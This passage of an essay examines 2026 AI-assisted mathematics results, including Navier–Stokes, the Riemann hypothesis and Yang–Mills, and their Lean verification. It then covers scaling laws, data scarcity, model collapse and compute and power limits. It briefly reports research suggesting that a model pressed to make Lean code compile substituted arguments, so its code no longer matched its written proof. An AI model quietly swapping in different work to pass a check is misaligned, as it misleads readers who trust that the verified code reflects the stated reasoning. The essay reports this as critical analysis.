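Finally, the theory would have to produce correct numbers. A model could easily write that gravity and acceleration are alike by chance or by picking it up from a leaked page. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave only about half the bending of starlight that general relativity predicts, so a model that had merely absorbed his paper would get the wrong answer. If a model derived the full value, about 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, along with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, it would be much harder to attribute the result to chance or leakage.

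## Whether the mathematics and physics results of 2026 show explanatory creativity

Testing a model on old text means giving a fairly weak model a problem that people have already solved. With an unsolved problem, developers can use their best model, and the solution can't be in its training data, though the pieces of it may be. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Two of them are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

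### The main results

The first of the two concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that they do, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

The second is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread along the number line as evenly as they can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude.

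| Date | Result | What people had contributed | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes: a smooth fluid can reach unlimited speed | A method that worked except that the force was not smooth | Lean accepts the code, but the written paper differs from it |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | About 4,000 problems, usually posed in one prompt | About 42% of main results in Lean that month |
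| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Proofs in up to three dimensions | Output published for experts to study |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | A general belief that it was true | Output published for experts to study |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | A programme of work from the 1980s | Five physicists accepted the Lean code; written proof unpublished |
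| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | A 1969 method, and Alpöge's steering | Several independent checkers; no readable proof |

Unlike a single success, the October manuscripts show how often the model succeeded. Each family of results contains a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, the model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

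The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space an infinitely thin needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the published proof as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves that mathematicians already knew would imply the Kakeya conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis proposes a limit on how fast any method can solve certain hard problems. Disproving it would not show that NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, since a method can take less than exponential time and still take far longer than polynomial time.

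Few people expected results like these so soon. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. We can know that a proof passed without reading it, but people still have to make sure that the kernel has no bug, that the author added no assumptions, and that the theorem stated in the file is the famous one.

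Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, and volunteers checked it within about a day. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a shared library of formal mathematics, then said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

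unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem also matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, so Alpöge could not have quietly substituted an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this definition to Mathlib. The code also proves a generalised version for one important family of functions, though not for all the functions to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

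The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it counts a problem as solved, so the listing casts no particular doubt on the proof.

A Lean check is much weaker evidence that an accompanying paper is correct. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof both as a 166-page paper and as Lean code, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. They show how this can happen using the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they told the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x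 + 1), and the code compiled, which confirmed the theorem but not the faulty proof.

In one of Bastounis and colleagues' Navier–Stokes examples, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another example, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues attribute such differences to how developers judge success, since a model that has to produce code that compiles may replace an argument it can't make work.

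The team doesn't claim that the paper is wrong. Its senior member, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But no program has checked the argument in the paper, which is what readers would rely on to learn why fluids can behave this way.

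Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning, this claim is about the general problem, so it is weak evidence of how hard any particular paper is to translate. The team did manage to compare parts of this paper, though they call the work slow and delicate.

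### How much of the solution already existed

Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. An AI system has since helped to solve such a problem, which those who think these systems now go beyond recombination can cite as evidence. But connecting existing areas is a kind of recombination, and we can't tell which of the two the proof took just from knowing that someone has proved the hypothesis.

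The earlier work is easier to trace for Navier–Stokes. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method that stacks infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved, that together produce unlimited speed. The force needed to drive each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents found how to make the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The missing step was hard enough that neither of them had managed it, but the agents did not have to invent the approach.

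OpenAI's staff also guided the search. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Staff assigned different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also had a program collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, which is about as many as a person working full-time would work in 440 years.

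It is also hard to tell what the model had learned from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working with Alpöge on the same approach, using OpenAI's products among others. He suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about that work than the company admits. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't search the training data, which is the obstacle Mossel describes.

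Some results of August look more like recombination. OpenAI announced them in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, saying that each solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised one of its key arguments from a 2016 paper of his, which the manuscript had not credited. Another showed that some groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, can't be approximated by simpler ones in a way mathematicians had hoped might always work. Its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* credits the model with patiently assembling puzzle pieces rather than making a profound leap. Yet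 Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result about groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

"Recombination" covers searches of very different difficulty. Suppose 10,000 papers might bear on a problem. They form about 50 million pairs, and a program could examine a good share of those. They also form about 8 × 10^17 sets of five, so finding the right five would take good judgement about which ideas belong together. Assessing the creativity of a proof that combined existing ideas therefore requires knowing how many there were and what led to them. By that standard, the result about groups is modest evidence of creativity. Nobody can yet say how the Riemann proof compares, because nobody has sorted its new ideas from its old ones.

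Under the earlier definition, an explanation is new to a model if it isn't in the training data and nobody could derive it by routine deduction. The solutions to the famous problems probably weren't in the training data. They also seem to have been beyond routine deduction for people, since experts had the same literature for years and didn't find them. It is less clear what counts as routine for 10,000 agents working in parallel.

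Critics can add that a program can do the criticism in mathematics, because it can reject any faulty proof. This explains only part of the Navier–Stokes result. The agents could run code, but the full translation into Lean began after they had reached their proof and took another 17 hours. They must have rejected many bad ideas themselves before that final check. The model may well have learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which case the ability could be much weaker in subjects without such answers.

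### A proof that nobody understands

A courier wants to divide ten parcels between two vans so that both carry the same weight. Each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, and the total is 151. A program tries all 512 ways of dividing the parcels and finds that none works. A person notices that 151 is odd, while two equal whole-number loads must add up to an even number. Both proofs could be verified in Lean, but only the second explains why the division is impossible, and it also applies to any other set of whole-number weights with an odd total.

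The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also imparting understanding, and mathematicians want both. So far the results of 2026 have mostly provided certainty. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate what is important from what is routine, though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Both spoke within about two weeks of the proof's release, so their remarks are better evidence about how it was written than about whether it contains new ideas.

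The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Alpöge released only the code, which he later conceded is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that it fails to advance mathematics as the hypothesis itself has.

But a very long proof can contain a short idea. Alpöge thinks much of the code may prove unnecessary, and his sketch already has a recognisable plan. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced that technique with a sequence of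 transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of X, where X is a quantity in the argument.

On this account, the overall strategy was Alpöge's and Stepanov's, while Claude supplied at least one decisive choice and much of the difficult work near the end, where Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him. He also warned that he had not mastered the mathematics in Claude's part, and that his description of it, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The division of credit could change once somebody understands the whole argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explaining the methods.

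If mathematicians find a clear new idea in the code, they will still have to determine where it came from. Kepler found his ellipses in Tycho Brahe's observations, and we credit the explanation to him rather than to Brahe's tables. A mathematician who simplifies a machine proof might likewise contribute the insight herself. The case that the idea came from the machine would be much stronger if the idea appeared in its working notes before any person stated it, or if the machine could use the idea to identify which related statements the method would also prove and where the method would fail. OpenAI has published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families of the October results.

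Expressing the idea badly wouldn't count against the machine. James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electricity and magnetism partly by imagining tiny mechanical vortices, and physicists later discarded the vortices and kept the equations. So a proof that nobody understands may hold an explanation that people can recover, or it may resemble the program that tried all 512 loadings, and Lean could certify the proof in either case.

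Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, it would show that a person could find a proof at about the same time as Claude. Comparing the two could also show whether Claude's proof contains an idea that Masullo's lacks.

### Who chose the problems

In nearly every case, people decided what the systems should work on. OpenAI ran its agents on all the open problems on the list the Clay Institute published in 2000. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a friend suggested the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, to Alpöge, who used Claude Fable 5 to disprove it in July. A famous problem also comes with information, because generations of mathematicians have judged it important, stated it precisely and recorded which methods fail.

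The closest thing to an exception came in August. Anthropic's staff had set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which it didn't solve at that stage. Anthropic says that Claude instead produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a failed attempt has produced something worth publishing is part of choosing a problem. But the result was close to the question people had posed, and the account comes from the company that sells Claude.

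Solving a large problem also means choosing smaller ones, because a proof depends on intermediate statements that nobody assigned. OpenAI's agents had to decide which of these to attempt, with some direction from staff, and they evidently chose well. But every statement had a known purpose, which was to help solve the prize problem. A researcher who opens a new field has to judge whether a question is worth years of work without knowing what the answer would lead to, and none of these results tested that ability.

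### Physics and new theories

OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows that the theory is mathematically sound but does not propose a new theory. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. A committee of five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the Yang–Mills problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

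Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. The other half of the prize problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, which could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Witten sees no earlier work on this half that an AI could build on as it built on Balaban's, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

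Lean can check whether a physicist's conclusions follow from her assumptions, but only observation can show whether the assumptions describe the world. Lorentz's ether theory, for example, was mathematically sound. Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity, written with GPT-6 Astra, appeared in November. Quantum gravity has few experiments because the predicted effects are usually far too small to measure. So however good the paper's mathematics is, it can't yet settle whether a model can find a true theory of nature.

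Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A contains new solutions and capabilities, such as the transistor. Their AI examples are systems that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins. Category B contains new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. Their AI examples include a formula for the concentration of dark matter, and formulas that language models have found for scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide. One such result, from February 2026, concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicists had worked out the simplest cases by hand, and the model guessed the general formula. Category C contains new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus and general relativity. The paper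 puts a question mark in the space for AI examples.

They consider the ability to pose the right questions, or to invent the principles that guide a new theory, the most important skill still missing, and they think the field has been moving away from it. People first predicted events in the sky from repeating patterns, then found laws like Kepler's, and later found principles that explained those laws. Early AI programs for physics searched data for explicit equations, but the most prominent recent ones are neural networks that predict very accurately without producing an explicit law.

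That history doesn't show a limit on what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to what people have chosen to build. A weather service, for example, needs good forecasts more than a new principle. Their categories also overlap. The equations that describe a black hole are one solution of general relativity, which puts them close to Category A, but they changed how physicists understood the whole theory.

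Another reason the question mark is weak evidence is that people rarely make such discoveries either. If there have been 20 since Newton published his laws in 1687, that is about one every 17 years. At that rate, a machine as productive as all physicists combined would have about an 11% chance of making one in two years. Systems able to do advanced research have not existed for much longer than two years, and their developers have mostly given them problems that someone had already stated.

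## Whether data, computing power and electricity will run short

Developers have improved language models largely by giving them more text and more computing power every year. If either runs short, the trends behind most forecasts of AGI will slow. The effect of a shortage depends on how much additional text or computing power improves a model, which researchers have measured quite precisely.

### What more data buys

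Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Developers can reduce these two terms but not E.

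Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the weights of the earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better with about the same computing power for training.

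Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula, which uses natural logarithms, is

loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Ten times as much text reduces the last term to 0.032 and the loss to 1.93, an improvement of about 2%. The typical probability that the model gives to the true token rises from 13.9% to 14.5%. Making the model ten times as large as well brings the loss down to 1.89, at 100 times the original cost. (The uncorrected constants make the gain from extra text about 60% larger.)

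A 2% improvement in the loss could reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Every token might have become slightly easier to predict, or one token in a hundred might have become about 70 times as probable while the rest stayed the same. The average loss would be the same in both cases, but the second could mean that the model has learned to do something new.

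Gradual improvement can also look sudden. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists such "emergent abilities" among the phenomena that test the limits of the scaling picture. So the formula can predict loss very accurately and still be of little use for predicting AGI. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) predicted the loss of a training run 33 times as large as those they had fitted, with an error of only 1.1%, but nobody has a similar formula for when a model will start proposing good theories.

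### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by Epoch AI. They converted several stores of data into tokens:

| Store | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
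| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Much of the text on the web is too poor to be useful, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, and could use the same text several times. Keeping a fifth of the indexed web and counting it three times, for example, gives about 306 trillion tokens, close to their central estimate of 300 trillion. Epoch AI gives a wide 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

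The largest known training set in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. In the paper's full model, the text most likely runs out in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. It would run out about a year earlier if developers trained models on much more text than the formula recommends, which they often do because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

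According to Fortune (2024), the same researchers predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2026, but this proved too pessimistic because developers found ways to get more out of the text they had.

By 2026, researchers were describing the shortage of training data as a present problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the available text covers only about a tenth of what the next large step in pretraining would need. Elon Musk has gone further, claiming that developers have exhausted all human data, which OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes. Outsiders can't check either position for the leading models, because their developers mostly don't publish the size of their training sets.

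The evidence is clearer that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing power but only 16% more text. Under the rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, they would want 32 times as much text.

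Buying more text would be of limited help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed platforms hold far more text, but using it would violate people's privacy, and several rival companies control it. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

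### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion weights on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. From some 400 training runs, they fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass,

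effective tokens = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original text. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so adding this gain to it would count repetition twice.

Kim and colleagues found that training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse, because it starts to memorise. They tried to prevent this with far more computing power and no new text. They penalised large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages memorising, and they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together these changes reached the same loss with about a fifth of the text. The team then trained one small model to imitate a group of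 eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

If the demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving would delay a shortage by a little over two years. But the main experiments used 200 million tokens, and 300 trillion is 1.5 million times as many. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist at larger scales. They base this on a fitted trend, which is reasonable, but the extrapolation is long.

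In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another improvement by hiding random words in the input while the model learned to predict the next one. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits poorly when text is scarce, because it treats the effects of model size and amount of text as separate, while a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The worked example above is therefore reliable only for fresh text.

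### Text that models write

A language model can write as much text as anyone wants to pay for. Roberts and colleagues say that by 2026 it was standard to have a model rewrite real documents in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In one experiment, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The new model beat the best model trained on the originals alone at every size they tried up to 3 billion weights.

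Rewriting text probably helps because a model learns a fact more reliably from several different wordings than from one wording repeated. But rewriting can't add a fact about the world that the originals neither stated nor implied, so at some point it must stop helping.

A model can also get worse when it is trained on another model's output, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text the previous one had written. The models got worse, and after five generations, a prompt about medieval church builders led to text about translation into more than 100 languages.

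When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor can't learn about it or pass it on. Repeating this removes more and more of the unusual material, until the text becomes uniform.

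The remedy is to keep the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. For *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories. Replacing the old data with each generation's output raised the loss every time, while adding the output to all the earlier data kept the loss level or reduced it. They proved a similar result for a much simpler statistical model. When data accumulates, the error added by each generation shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

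Synthetic text can make a model worse even when it doesn't cause collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on an accumulating mixture of real and synthetic text can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* warns that even a small synthetic share can cause damage. These findings are compatible with the success of Roberts and colleagues, who rewrote real documents and controlled the mixture, whereas the collapse experiments fed model output back into training indiscriminately. Developers who collect new text from the web have less control over the mixture. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023, to limit how much model-written text they included.

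### Fields without an automatic check

Synthetic data works best where a program can reject the bad examples. In mathematics and programming, a model can keep attempting new problems and learn from the ones it gets right, as AlphaProof did. This kind of learning isn't limited by the size of the web, although researchers disagree about how far it creates new abilities.

Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether this success would extend to work that is hard to verify. If an expert needs an hour to judge a legal strategy, a million judgements would take about 500 years of full-time work, while a program can run a million short tests in a day. Using another model as the judge is faster, but if it shares the first model's mistakes, training will reinforce them.

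Companies could also hope that reasoning learned in mathematics carries over to law or history. Some of it evidently does, but the weak results METR reported on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments suggest that the transfer is incomplete. The remaining option is for AI to learn from what happens in the world, as Sutton proposes. Villalobos and colleagues think this will probably be necessary for AI to surpass human knowledge of the real world, but the outcomes it would learn from can take years to arrive.

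### What a child learns from

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, or 160,000 times as many. Critics of language models often take this ratio as proof that the architecture is wrong.

The child also sees, hears and touches things. If each eye sends the brain a megabyte a second, a common rough estimate, then a four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has received about 126 terabytes through the eyes. The model's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had more data, though most of it is repetitive because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Vision can't be the whole explanation, since children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason.

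Children inherit something too. Transformer notes that babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. But the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have supplied a large store of facts, though it could have supplied a good way of learning.

Children therefore prove that it's possible to learn language from far less text, but we can't tell from the comparison what makes the difference, because a child and a language model differ in architecture, way of learning, senses and ability to act. The model also learns things that a ten-year-old doesn't, such as how to write in dozens of languages or summarise tax law, and part of the extra text supplies that knowledge.

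A fairer test would hold the architecture fixed and measure how much less text it could be trained on. Kim and colleagues did roughly that, and cut the text needed fivefold by changing only the training. Fivefold is still far short of 160,000-fold, so a better architecture could matter a great deal, but the ratio alone can't show that one is necessary.

### Chips, electricity and money

Quadrupling computing power every year can't continue for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a training run large enough to use up the stock of text would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second and needed a kilowatt of power, including cooling, finishing that run in 100 days would take 5.8 million chips. They would draw nearly six gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

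That is enormous but plausible. Further growth would be harder to supply. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity every year, a fourfold annual increase in computing power still needs almost three times as much electricity each year. At that rate, demand rises from one gigawatt to 100 in about four and a half years, and 100 gigawatts is about a fifth of what the United States uses on average. Power lines take much longer to build than data centres. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centres, and that upgrading transmission often takes many years. They also listed the capacity of chip factories as a possible constraint.

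Money also limits how far computing power can grow. In the most generous projections that Villalobos and colleagues used, spending on computing power rises to 1% of the world's output, or roughly $1 trillion a year. That is a thousand times the cost of a $1 billion training run. Once spending reached that level, computing power could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the economy expanded, unless AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

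### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress will slow for a different reason. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift in the use of computing power from pretraining to inference, which means running the finished model. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

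Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's argument before answering it. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so the gains depend on someone paying for that reasoning each time the model is used. He also argues that reinforcement learning takes far more computing power than inference to produce the same improvement. His evidence is two graphs of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with its o1 model. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning instead of two, or 10,000 times the computing power.

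Epoch accepts that having a model reason for longer is often the cheaper way to improve a result, but doubts that the cost will stay high. The price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens of output to score 27% on FrontierMath, and by December a newer one needed 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $500 after two years.

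Epoch also considers the 10,000 figure weak, because it comes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on their horizontal axes. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement from reinforcement learning. Epoch concedes that small, cheap models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, which would make prices seem to fall faster than they do.

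They also disagree about how the cost of AI agents has changed. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's chart shows AI completing longer and longer tasks but doesn't show what those tasks cost to complete. If using a model for a ten-hour job costs more than paying a person to do it, the longer time horizon has little practical value.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a bigger job costs more whoever does it. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $100, and a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $1,000. The model's bill is ten times higher for the longer job, but it is still 5% of the person's. Ord's worry would be justified if that percentage kept rising. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research found that it had not risen across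 successive leading models. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

Present evidence favors Epoch and Redwood's position on cost. Ord's point about the source of the gains is harder to dismiss. If developers have already made most of the easy increases in reinforcement learning and reasoning time, further progress will depend more on new ideas and on the slower growth in chips and power stations.

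### Delay or prevention

Most of these shortages would delay AGI. If AGI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest training runs, getting there would take five years with computing power quadrupling every year, or 17 years if growth slowed to 50% a year. In the slower case, a forecast of AGI by 2030 would be badly wrong, but AGI would still arrive if people kept investing through the much longer wait. They might not, and a collapse in funding could add decades.

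A shortage could prevent AGI only if every workable design needed more than people could ever supply. This is very unlikely for electricity, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over its first 20 years. The 100-day training run described above would use about four million times as much. Engineers may never match the brain's efficiency, but no law of physics requires AGI to consume power on the scale of a country.

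A particular method could still reach a permanent limit. If pretraining needed a million times as much human writing as exists to reach AGI, no amount of money could supply it, and developers would have to find a method that learns more from less data. That would refute the claim that present methods can reach AGI, but other methods still might. Slow feedback in fields without automatic checks is a different obstacle. More chips can help researchers choose better experiments, but they can't make a ten-year medical trial finish in one year.
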